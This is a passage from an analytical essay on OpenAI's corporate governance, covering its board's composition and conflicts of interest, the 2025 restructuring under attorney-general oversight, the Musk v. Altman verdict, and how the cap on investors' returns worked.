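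Fried and Reiter argue more broadly that directors who answer to nobody may harm both the investors and their own cause. They compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors had the power to protect its social mission against its owner, Unilever. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they believed that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories was inconsistent with its values. Unilever responded by handing the business in Israel to the licensee, who can now sell there indefinitely, which is the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter think the board's actions backfired in the same way at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and several of the people most concerned with safety later left.

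The comparison is useful, though it rests on two companies, and Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The two boards also had very different powers, since Ben & Jerry's directors could not direct the company's money or staff, while OpenAI's had full legal control of both. Fried and Reiter overstate their case when they write that OpenAI's directors thought the mission "required" wiping out the company. The director who answered Kwon said only that its destruction "could be consistent" with the mission, and a board may need to keep that option open without wanting to use it.

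### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

The attorneys general had far more influence once OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. OpenAI Nonprofit would have kept a large stake but lost control.

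OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. It told employees it had done so after talking to civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. The officials apparently preserved the board's control without going to court. OpenAI completed the reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The reorganisation also removed the cap on investors' returns and renamed the charity the OpenAI Foundation. The new company is OpenAI Group PBC.

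The terms below come from Fried and Reiter and the agreement with the California Attorney General.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The charity's directors controlled it through a company the charity owned. | The charity appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. |
| What its directors must consider | The charity's mission came first. | On safety and security, only the mission. On other matters, a balance of the mission, shareholders' finances and other people's interests. |
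| Investors' power over directors | None. | Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the charity chooses the replacements. |
| The charity's vetoes | It had no separate vetoes, since its own board was in charge. | It can block changes to the mission, sales of major assets and new shares with votes for directors. |

OpenAI Group's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security, and a committee of the charity's board can halt a release. On other matters, the directors must balance the mission against other interests, which gives them more freedom to favour profit than the charity's board had before. Fried and Reiter think this duty to balance will protect investors very little, because Delaware law gives no guidance on how to strike the balance and makes directors' decisions hard to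 challenge. The same freedom could also let directors give the mission less weight than OpenAI's founders would have wanted.

How widely the mission-only rule applies depends largely on what counts as "safety and security". Releasing a model that might help people make weapons clearly counts, but spending less on alignment research in order to launch a product sooner is easier to present as ordinary business. Fried and Reiter expect safety questions to arise in many AI projects, which would give the rule a wide reach. But the directors will often be the first to decide whether a question falls under it.

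The arrangement also relies on the same people keeping two roles apart. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every director of the charity also sits on OpenAI Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends as an observer. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". California gave the charity a year to have at least one more director who serves only on its board, and required annual training for anyone on both boards about their duties to each. Without such steps, a director might vote for a profitable project in one meeting and have to judge its effect on humanity in the next.

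California's agreement also adds outside scrutiny, which was lacking before 2023. Members of the charity's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a deal at the charity's expense. OpenAI Group must publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Disputes over the agreement go to a state court in San Francisco.

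These conditions make it much harder for OpenAI to give up the nonprofit's control quietly, but they do not rule it out. The charity's control depends on a special class of shares, and under the agreement the charity's board decides whether to surrender them. The attorney general gets 21 days' notice, which allows time to object or go to court, but has no automatic veto. The attorney general relied on information from OpenAI in deciding not to object, and reserved the right to act if that information turned out to be wrong. The directors can still choose their own successors, as they have been able to since 2015, so a future board could decide that control was not worth keeping.

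### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit gave a court the chance to rule on OpenAI's early promises. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Brockman had broken it by turning OpenAI into a commercial business. He had to show that he had given his money for a specific charitable purpose, which OpenAI had accepted and then betrayed, but he did not have to show that the directors had misjudged what was best for humanity.

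In March 2025 the judge refused to stop OpenAI's reorganisation while the case continued. She thought the founders' emails were "highly suggestive" but called Musk's chance of proving a trust "a toss-up". Fortune (2025) reported her saying that if the donations had created a trust, the balance of fairness between the parties would "certainly tip" towards Musk, and that she strongly indicated she would then be inclined to stop the nonprofit from losing control.

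Some people worried about AI risk read the judge's order in *Musk v. OpenAI* as a sign that she thought the reorganisation would betray the public and wanted the attorneys general to step in. The blog post *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* argues against this reading, because everything she wrote about the public interest depended on whether a trust existed. The post's interpretation seems better, since she emphasised the word "if" herself and a judge has to consider the public interest whenever someone asks for a preliminary injunction.

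The judge sent Musk's case to trial in the spring of 2026, against OpenAI's wishes. By then, his remaining allegations were only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had made profits that the law should require them to give up. Fortune (2026) explained before the trial that the jury's verdict would be advisory and the judge would make the final decision. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars from the defendants, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

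The nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, AP reported, and the judge accepted their verdict the same day. They answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. Even a ruling on those questions might not have settled the argument between Kwon and the board, which concerned the directors' duties under the certificate rather than OpenAI's promises to one donor.

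The documents Musk received help explain the timing defence. He did not reply to the draft terms of August 2018 or to the draft public announcement that Altman sent him in March 2019. But in January 2026 the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was, or that the charity had transferred nearly all its assets. A donor in that position could know that a charity was changing without knowing how much it was giving up. An attorney general can demand such details from a charity, which is one reason the law gives that official the main responsibility for protecting the public's interest.

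Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. No public reports appear to confirm that he has filed it. If he does and wins, the first question will probably be whether he sued in time. He would still have to prove that there was a trust and that OpenAI had broken it.

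## Who sat on the board and the rules on equity and conflicts

OpenAI's directors answered to no investor and were unlikely to face a court, so a great deal depended on who they were and what they stood to gain. OpenAI set two rules about their finances when it announced the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019:

1. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time.
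2. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners (investors and employees) might conflict with the mission. This included any decision about payouts to them.

The first rule allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the business, which meant at most three on a board of eight or two on a board of six. It did not limit the size of a stake or stop directors who had one from trying to persuade the others. Those directors were likely to be OpenAI's own executives, who knew far more about the company than the outside directors did.

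The second rule barred directors with a financial stake from the votes where money was most likely to sway them. If the board had to choose between paying investors and spending more on safety research, only directors without a stake would decide. But OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a vote fell under the rule. The rule clearly covered payouts. Releasing a model early, electing a new director or dismissing the chief executive could also change the value of a stake, yet a director who held one could present any of these decisions as ordinary business.

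Both rules covered only stakes in the partnership. A director could own part of a supplier, run a competing company or be married to a rival's founder without breaking either rule.

People later described the rules loosely. Altman left the voting rule off the list of safeguards he gave the Senate in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI, but the actual rule was less strict, and two directors who were also employees, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had stakes.

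### The directors from March 2019 to November 2023

Eight people sat on the board when OpenAI announced the for-profit subsidiary, and five of them did not work for OpenAI. By November 2023 the board had six directors, including three non-employees.

| Director | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | December 2015, as a founder | 17 November 2023, when the other directors removed him |
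| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and the board's chair | By the end of 2017 | 17 November 2023, when the board removed him; he then quit the company |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | By the end of 2017 | Still a director on 17 November 2023 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy | March 2017, as part of its grant | Autumn 2021, because his wife was helping to start Anthropic |
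| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn and venture capitalist | March 2018, apparently without an announcement | Early 2023, over his ties to other AI companies |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | April 2018, after Musk left | Still a director on 17 November 2023 |
| Sue Yoon | Worked in venture capital and later robotics | September 2018, apparently without an announcement | November 2019, for unknown reasons |
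| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | 2018; how OpenAI chose her is unclear | Still a director on 17 November 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Musk's company Neuralink and an OpenAI adviser since 2016 | 2019 or 2020 | 23 March 2023, without a public explanation |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman and CIA officer | 3 May 2021 | 13 July 2023, to run for president |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | 8 September 2021, to work on safety and long-term risks | Still a director on 17 November 2023 |

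Most of these dates come from *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, for which the blogger Loeber compared tax filings with archived web pages the day after the board dismissed Altman. He found that OpenAI had published conflicting lists of directors. The announcement of 11 March 2019 named Zilis as a director, but a new OpenAI homepage published the same day named Yoon instead. The 2019 tax return listed Yoon, and Zilis first appeared in the 2020 return. Five of the eight directors were outsiders whichever of the two held the seat, but anyone relying on the board to keep OpenAI safe could not easily have found out who was on it.

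### Why the empty seats stayed empty

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, six of them outsiders. Three of the outsiders, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, left within about six months, which cut the board to six members and the outsiders' share from two-thirds to half. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called six an unusually small number of directors for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

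The directors could not agree on who should fill the board's vacancies. This was one of the main subjects of more than a year of arguments, the software developer Willison wrote in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, summarising a New York Times report. Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before his dismissal, according to *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (Albergotti, 2023).

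A new director needed the votes of a majority of the existing directors. From March to July, outsiders held four of the seven seats and could have filled the vacancies if they had agreed among themselves, so a split between employees and outsiders does not explain the whole delay. After Hurd left in July, the board had three employees and three outsiders, and each group could have blocked the other's candidates. A new director might also have decided later disputes, which gave both sides a reason to leave a seat empty rather than give it to an opponent.

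Four directors removed Altman, and they would still have been a majority of seven if one of the three departed directors had stayed. A tie would have required two more opponents. The vote count therefore doesn't support Loeber's view that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one had stayed. Albergotti makes a better case for a single director's influence, suggesting that Hoffman might have had enough stature to talk the others out of removing Altman.

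### How many votes it took to dismiss the chief executive

If all six directors voted, dismissing Altman took four votes, so the three outsiders needed the vote of at least one employee director. The bylaws OpenAI adopted in January 2016 complicate this count slightly. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes a copy of the bylaws.

Under those bylaws, the board could remove an officer, with or without cause, by a majority vote of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum. A quorum was a majority of the directors in office, or four when the board had six.

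| Directors at the meeting | Quorum? | Votes needed | Could the three outsiders win alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outsiders | No | None possible | No |
| Three outsiders and one employee | Yes | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| Three outsiders and two employees | Yes | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| All six | Yes | 4 of 6 | No |

The outsiders therefore needed at least one employee to attend, but not necessarily to agree with them. The three employees could have protected Altman by all attending or all staying away. If only one or two had attended, the outsiders could have dismissed him.

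The bylaws let any two directors call a special meeting, with 48 hours' notice to all directors if given by email or telephone. The notice had to give the date, place and time, but did not have to state the purpose. The directors could also act in writing without a meeting, but only if all of them consented. Altman was a director and was unlikely to consent to his own dismissal.

The directors could get around his refusal because they were also the charity's members. As members, they could remove a fellow director by written consent, without prior notice, if enough of them signed to win a vote of the full membership. On a board of six, four signatures could remove Altman and Brockman as directors, and the remaining four could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. Three directors had no reliable way to do this.

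The bylaws may have changed before 2023. The 2016 version allowed no more than seven directors, and OpenAI had eight by 2019, so it had either amended the limit or ignored it. But the threshold for dismissing the chief executive was probably the same. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk at the 2026 trial, concluded that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so until October 2025, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), an article on the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks. Dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors.

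The 2019 voting rule could also have changed the count. Dismissing a chief executive might badly hurt investors, so the board could have treated it as a decision where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Brockman and Sutskever would then have been unable to vote because of their stakes, leaving only Altman and the three outsiders to vote. The board does not seem to have read the rule this way, since Sutskever joined the outsiders in removing Altman.

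### What OpenAI meant by "majority independent"

Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the board "remains majority independent". This was true in the ordinary sense, since four of its seven directors did not work for OpenAI. It stopped being true two months later, when Hurd left and three of the six remaining directors were outsiders.

OpenAI could have kept a majority of independent directors on paper by counting Altman as independent, because he held no equity directly. Fried and Reiter describe him as an independent director in a footnote about the equity rule. But independent directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive, and OpenAI has since counted him separately. OpenAI reported nine voting directors, eight of them independent, in its *Form 990* for 2024, the yearly tax return of a US charity. It also lists Altman apart from the independent directors on its current page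 about its structure.

The earlier tax returns show that whether the board had an independent majority depended on the definition of independence. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 listed eight voting directors. Five were outsiders, but only four directors counted as independent under the form's definition, which considers pay and certain business dealings involving directors and their families. By that definition, the board did not have an independent majority in 2020. This did not break the 2019 rules, which concerned only stakes in the partnership, but it makes Altman's word "remains" somewhat generous. In OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2022, all six outsiders on the nine-person board counted as independent.

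### Financial interests beyond direct equity

Altman had an indirect interest in OpenAI through a fund run by Y Combinator, which he used to lead. The fund made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full time. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged Altman at the 2026 trial for telling senators he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning this interest.

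Altman's indirect interest was probably too small to affect his judgement much, but it mattered for the first rule, which allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes. After Hurd left, the board had six members. Two directors with stakes were a minority, but three would have been half, so OpenAI could satisfy the rule only if Altman's interest did not count as a stake.

Altman also legally owned and controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund until 2024. OpenAI had set up the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outside investors, and its holdings were worth about $325 million by 2023. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had neither invested his own money in the fund nor held any financial interest in it. Even if that is right, he had the final say over which start-ups received money, and he would have remained the fund's legal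 owner if he had not returned as chief executive.

Altman and Brockman both owned stakes in Helion, a nuclear energy company that OpenAI was considering as a major source of electricity. According to *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Zilis testified that the technology was still speculative and that discussions of the deal had lacked "candor" and "substance", and Brockman answered that the deal was only a non-binding plan for future agreements. When Molo questioned Altman about OpenAI's dealings with companies he had invested in, Altman said that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

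The 2016 bylaws covered deals of this kind. A contract between the charity and a company that a director partly owned could stand if the director disclosed the interest and a majority of the disinterested directors approved the contract in good faith, or if the contract was fair to the charity. As written, these terms applied only to the charity's own contracts, but after 2019 the for-profit subsidiary did most of the business. OpenAI also had a separate conflict-of-interest policy. In its *Form 990* for 2021, it described enforcing that policy by having the charity's secretary remind directors and officers of it once a year and answer their questions. That may be enough for people who want to follow the policy, but it is unlikely to catch deliberate violations.

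Brockman's and Sutskever's stakes were different because the 2019 rules expressly allowed them. The stakes gave both men a reason to want the subsidiary to grow. The voting rule was meant to address that conflict of interest, but it could work only if somebody invoked it.

### Ties to rival companies

Karnofsky had a conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. Anthropic announced its first funding in May 2021, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that autumn, so he was a director for some months while his wife was building a competitor. He gave the potential conflict as his reason for leaving. According to the New York Times report that Willison quotes, a senior scientist who later founded Anthropic, presumably Dario Amodei, had gone to OpenAI's board with other researchers and tried to have Altman pushed out. If that is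 right, Karnofsky had to choose between the chief executive and his brother-in-law.

Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors in OpenAI LP. He also sat on Microsoft's board, and in 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which made a competing chatbot called Pi. In March 2023 he announced that he was leaving OpenAI's board voluntarily to avoid the appearance of a conflict. But Albergotti reported that Altman had insisted Hoffman go and that Hoffman was privately unhappy about it. Hoffman told people that he had only a small role at Inflection, which he said existed largely to help his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. He declined to comment on Albergotti's story, and Altman did not respond.

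D'Angelo stayed, though his conflict was arguably more direct than Hoffman's. His company Quora had built Poe, a service that gave people access to chatbots, including OpenAI's, and competed with ChatGPT. Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned as soon as he began working on it. D'Angelo later described Poe as more of a partner to OpenAI than a rival. Poe could be both, since a company can depend on OpenAI's models and still compete for its users. Still, it is hard to see a principle that would require Hoffman to leave but allow D'Angelo to stay.

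Altman's reported role in Hoffman's departure points to a weakness in how OpenAI handled conflicts of interest. The board was supposed to supervise the chief executive, yet he could press a director to leave by citing a conflict. His concern about Inflection was reasonable, but even if it was sincere, this gave him some influence over who supervised him.

### Zilis and Musk

Zilis worked for Musk's companies Tesla and Neuralink and often carried messages between him and OpenAI's other founders. When he left the board in February 2018, she texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He told her to, and said he would try to hire three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. She became a director of OpenAI a year or two later.

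In 2021 she gave birth to Musk's twins. She had agreed with him to keep this confidential and did not tell the board. Brockman, a friend of hers for more than a decade, testified that he learned from press reports that Musk was the father. She then told him that she had conceived through in vitro fertilisation and that her relationship with Musk was platonic. Luciano-Adams reported that other directors wanted to remove her, but Brockman and Altman voted to let her stay. Brockman said they trusted her to manage the conflict.

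At the trial, Zilis said that passing information to Musk was "certainly not" part of her job on the board. She said her 2018 text was an attempt to find out whether he still wanted to be involved with OpenAI. She had kept the twins' paternity secret because of the security risks of being close to him. Her voting record gives some support to her account, since she approved OpenAI's deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, although she testified that she had come to share Musk's fear that Microsoft had captured the company.

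Votes are weak evidence on the main worry, that Musk might learn OpenAI's plans, because a director can vote loyally and still reveal too much in private. The equity rules did not cover this risk, and the board could not weigh a relationship it did not know about. Zilis left in March 2023 without giving a public reason. One of Loeber's readers, citing the news site Semafor, linked her departure to Musk's growing public criticism of OpenAI.

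### Toner, McCauley and their shared outlook

Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, where Toner had worked. Loeber argued that they were so closely tied to one "ideological organization" that their votes were not independent. He also saw a hint of a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic, and suspected that Karnofsky had chosen Toner to take over his seat.

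A reader replied that Open Philanthropy's agreement with OpenAI lasted only three years and had expired by then, so Karnofsky might have suggested Toner but could not have imposed her. Another objected to calling the research group highly ideological. Neither woman would obviously have made money if Anthropic did well, and concern about AI risk was close to the purpose every director was bound to serve. Still, two directors who read the same research and trust the same advisers may make the same mistake, which matters more on a board of six than on a board of twelve.

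### Did having no stake make for better directors?

The argument for outside directors without equity is that they are freer to reject a profitable but dangerous system. A director with a large stake would lose a fortune by voting to shelve it. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner would have lost little or nothing through OpenAI's equity, so they could consider the danger without weighing their own finances.

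Fried and Reiter object that directors without equity may have no reason to favour profit, but they also have no resulting reason to serve the mission well. A company can tie a director's pay to its share price, but nobody can measure the benefit to humanity precisely enough to pay directors for it. Fried and Reiter say critics usually fear that such directors will do too little and give way to investors, business partners and staff. They add that the directors may also do too much, because they do not bear the consequences of a reckless decision.

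Together these two predictions cover almost any way that a board could fail, which makes them hard to test. They also leave out motives other than money. Toner, for example, had built her career on AI policy, and handling a crisis badly could have damaged her reputation. The objection is strongest for routine work, such as reading documents and asking awkward questions, because doing too little of it is unlikely to hurt a director's reputation.

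Routine oversight also takes time. Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, a summary of tax data, shows that the 2024 filing listed the economist Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the November 2023 crisis, as a director working five hours a week. If the three earlier outsiders worked similar hours, together they put in less than half of one executive's working week. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* shows that in 2021 organisations related to the charity paid Zilis $100,000 and Hurd $67,433, while Hoffman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner received nothing. These fees did not count as equity, but a director who wanted to keep one would have had some reason to stay on good terms with colleagues.

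The outsiders' lack of backing was probably a bigger problem. At an ordinary start-up, a director chosen by a major investor can threaten to withhold the next round of funding. OpenAI's outsiders did not represent investors, who had other ways to get what they wanted. An expert told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI's investors had little formal say but "have a lot to say because they provide the capital". Fried and Reiter quote two scholars, Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who call the influence of such directors "largely symbolic". That overstates the case, because OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive with four signatures, but it is a fair warning about what might happen after a dismissal.

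Giving the outside directors equity would not have solved this. Investors would have been more sympathetic to them, but only because the directors would have had the same reason to keep a profitable project going. Paying all of them for a day or two a week, and giving them a small staff who did not report to Altman, would have secured more of their attention without tying their income to OpenAI's profits. They would still have needed people inside the company willing to carry out an unpopular order.

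## The cap on investors' returns

OpenAI could withhold equity from its outside directors, but it had to offer investors and employees a share of the profits to raise billions of dollars and hire top researchers. Its safeguard for them was a limit on how much each could ever receive.

### How the cap worked

Suppose an investor put in an amount *I*, negotiated a cap multiple *c*, and held a right to a share *s* of whatever profit OpenAI paid out. If *P* is all the profit OpenAI ever distributed, the investor received the smaller of two sums:

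investor's payout = min(*s* × *P*, *c* × *I*)

OpenAI Nonprofit took everything left after the investors and employees had received their payouts.

In the first round, in 2019, *c* was 100, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. The price of the stake determined how much OpenAI had to distribute before an investor reached that cap. *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla invested $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, which bought him 5% of the company. At that price, a $10 million investment bought 1%, so the investor would receive 1% of OpenAI's distributions until they totaled $100 billion, and nothing after that.

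The total payout at which an investor reaches the cap doesn't depend on how much they invested. Their share is their investment divided by OpenAI's valuation at the time, so they reach the cap when total payouts equal the cap multiple times that valuation. For the first round, that is 100 times $1 billion, or $100 billion. When OpenAI later issued new stakes to other people, early investors' shares shrank, which raised the threshold. A first-round investor whose share had fallen from 1% to 0.5% would reach their $1 billion cap only after OpenAI had paid out $200 billion.

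An exhibit at the 2026 trial listed some of the first investors. Besides Khosla's $50 million, it showed $50 million from Reid Hoffman's foundation, $20 million from the University of Michigan, $10 million from a Y Combinator fund and $3 million from a trust of the Google engineer Paul Buchheit. At 100 times their money, these five could have received $13.3 billion between them. The exhibit gave Michigan's stake a "target redemption value" of $2 billion. This is more likely to be the cap, since it is exactly 100 times $20 million, although The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* took it to be the stake's current worth.

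### The order of payment

OpenAI did not publish the order in which it would pay investors and employees. The best account comes from documents that Fortune obtained when Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in January 2023, which Kahn (2023) described in *The inside story of ChatGPT*. Under these terms, the first investors would recover their original investment before anyone else was paid. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its total investment of $13 billion, and 49% until it had made $92 billion. The other investors and the employees would also get 49%, until they had made about $150 billion. After that, the profits would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Kahn wrote that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft".

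The two 49% shares leave 2%, which matches the direct stake of about 2% that news reports in 2023 gave the charity. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites those reports. The table below applies these terms to OpenAI's profits. It assumes that the $92 billion includes Microsoft's original $13 billion, and that the other investors and employees got the remaining quarter while Microsoft was recovering its money. It leaves out the repayment of the first investors' capital, which was comparatively tiny.

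| Profit paid out by OpenAI | Microsoft | Other investors and employees | OpenAI Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $17 billion | 75% ($13 billion) | 25% ($4 billion) | Nothing |
| Next $161 billion | 49% ($79 billion) | 49% ($79 billion) | 2% ($3 billion) |
| Next $136 billion | Nothing | 49% ($67 billion) | 51% ($69 billion) |
| Everything above about $315 billion | Nothing | Nothing | 100% |

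The charity would have received about $3 billion of the first $178 billion that OpenAI distributed. It would have received all further profits only after OpenAI had distributed about $315 billion, nearly four times Microsoft's annual pre-tax profit at the time. For 2022, OpenAI projected revenue of under $30 million and a loss of more than $500 million.

It is unclear exactly who would be repaid first and who was subject to the $150 billion limit. *Microsoft Plans to Invest $10B in OpenAI*, a forum post, quotes an earlier Fortune report on the same documents. According to that report, the documents called those to be repaid first "first close partners" but did not clearly identify them. The report also applied the $150 billion limit to venture capitalists buying in that year's share sale, whereas Kahn's article applies it to all the other investors and the employees.

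### Sharing the wealth and slowing the race

People said the cap would spread the wealth from AGI beyond a small group of investors and weaken the profit motive that might push OpenAI to build AGI recklessly. It was much better suited to spreading the wealth than to weakening the profit motive.

Greg Brockman wrote in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, it would be worth far more than any existing company, and that "all but a fraction" of that value would go back to the world. His claim holds if the profits are big enough. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* (Lovely, 2025) used estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to value an OpenAI that had built AGI at $30.9 trillion. A Microsoft payout of $92 billion would be 0.3% of that.

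But the money would have gone to a charity, so the public would have benefited only if the directors spent it well. OpenAI Nonprofit had little experience of doing this. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged at the trial that he knew of no full-time employees at the charity before March 2026, and of no grants it had made, GeekWire reported.

It is harder to see how the cap affects racing among AI developers. An investor with a 5% share gains five cents from each extra dollar of distributed profit, as in an ordinary company, until the cap is reached, and nothing after that. The cap can therefore change an investor's incentives only when a decision might take profits past the cap.

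In a hypothetical case, OpenAI could develop its technology carefully and pay out $50 billion for certain, or rush and have a 10% chance of paying out $1 trillion and a 90% chance of paying out nothing. An investor with an uncapped 5% share would expect $2.5 billion from the careful plan and $5 billion from rushing, and so might favour rushing. If the same investor's return were capped at $5 billion, rushing would be worth only $0.5 billion on average, and the careful plan would be worth five times as much.

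If rushing instead offered a 60% chance of $100 billion, the investor would expect $3 billion from it with or without the cap, and would still prefer it to the careful plan. A cap at this level discourages gambling on a small chance of an enormous fortune, but not an ordinary commercial race for tens of billions.

OpenAI was in the second kind of race. Mira Murati, who then ran its partnerships, wrote in notes from 2022 that people inside the company most often cited a goal of $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders needed to see this figure to justify their next investment, according to Murati's deposition, which GeekWire found among the court filings. Even an undiluted first-round investor would have reached the cap only at $100 billion, a thousand times that target.

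The cap also gave the charity a financial incentive to take risks. Under the January 2023 terms, it would have received less than $1 billion from the certain $50 billion in the first example, but about $758 billion if OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion. A 10% chance of the larger sum is worth more than 100 times the smaller sum. The directors had a duty to the mission and were not supposed to maximise the charity's income, but a director who considered only the money would have had a much stronger reason to gamble than any investor did.

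### When would investors have reached the cap?

OpenAI's valuation gives a rough idea of how close the first investors came to the cap of 100 times their investment. A stake bought at a valuation of $1 billion would have been worth 100 times its price once OpenAI was worth $100 billion, if the investor's percentage had stayed the same. But those percentages shrank as OpenAI issued stakes to Microsoft, employees and new investors. The table's last column shows how much of its original percentage an investor needed to have kept to reach 100 times the investment on paper.

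| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Share of the original percentage needed to reach 100x |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $14 billion | Out of reach |
| January 2023 | $29 billion | Out of reach |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | 64% |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 20% |

The whole time people concerned about AI risk were citing the cap as a safeguard, it was too high to affect what an investor would gain from a typical business decision. In January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to its largest investment, a first-round investor's stake could have been worth at most 29 times what they had put in, even without dilution.

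By October 2025 the five investors listed on the trial exhibit could probably have reached the cap. They had put in $133 million, or about 13% of a company worth $1 billion. To get 100 times that amount, $13.3 billion, they needed a combined stake of 2.7% at the new valuation. Microsoft held about 27% and the charity 26%, which left 47% for everyone else.

These are paper values, whereas the cap limited the cash that OpenAI paid out. OpenAI had not yet made any profit to distribute, and by Lovely's account it expected to burn through $115 billion by 2029. Estimates of its value also varied widely. During the 2025 negotiations, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. At the lowest of these figures, a first investor would have needed to keep 82% of their original percentage stake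 to reach the cap, which is very unlikely after so many funding rounds.

### From 100 times to seven, and up again

After the first round the multiples came down, as OpenAI had predicted. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, the company's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. That is a multiple of about seven, or about eight if the $92 billion was profit on top of the original investment. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that the figure came out in court during Nadella's testimony. Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero.

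Investors with a lower multiple could still take more in total. Microsoft could make $92 billion at seven times its money, while the five first-round investors could have made $13.3 billion at 100 times theirs. Later investors' caps were also harder to reach than the fall from 100 to seven suggests, because these investors bought at much higher prices. By the formula above, someone who invested at a valuation of $29 billion with a cap of seven would reach it once OpenAI had distributed $203 billion, twice the threshold for an undiluted investor from 2019.

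In an email of 14 July 2019, days before Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment, its finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. She was not sure that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling OpenAI computing through Azure, its cloud service, than from any capped return. Because the cap did not apply to those sales, Microsoft could benefit from OpenAI's growth even after reaching its limit. This weakens the argument that a cap would remove Microsoft's reason to want more.

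Smith's memo also contained a footnote that mattered more than the headline figure. From 2025, the limit would rise by 20% a year. The Information and The Economist had reported such a rise in 2023, but OpenAI did not acknowledge it at the time. Compounding makes it very large:

| Yearly rises | Multiple of the original cap | Microsoft's limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $92 billion |
| 4 | 2.1 | $191 billion |
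| 6 | 3.0 | $275 billion |
| 13 | 10.7 | $984 billion |

At 20% a year, the cap would have doubled in about four years and grown tenfold in about thirteen. Alex Irpan had asked in 2019 what would stop OpenAI from raising the cap from 100 times to 1,000 times. If the 20% rise covered the first investors too, their cap would have passed 1,000 times in the late 2030s without another decision by anyone.

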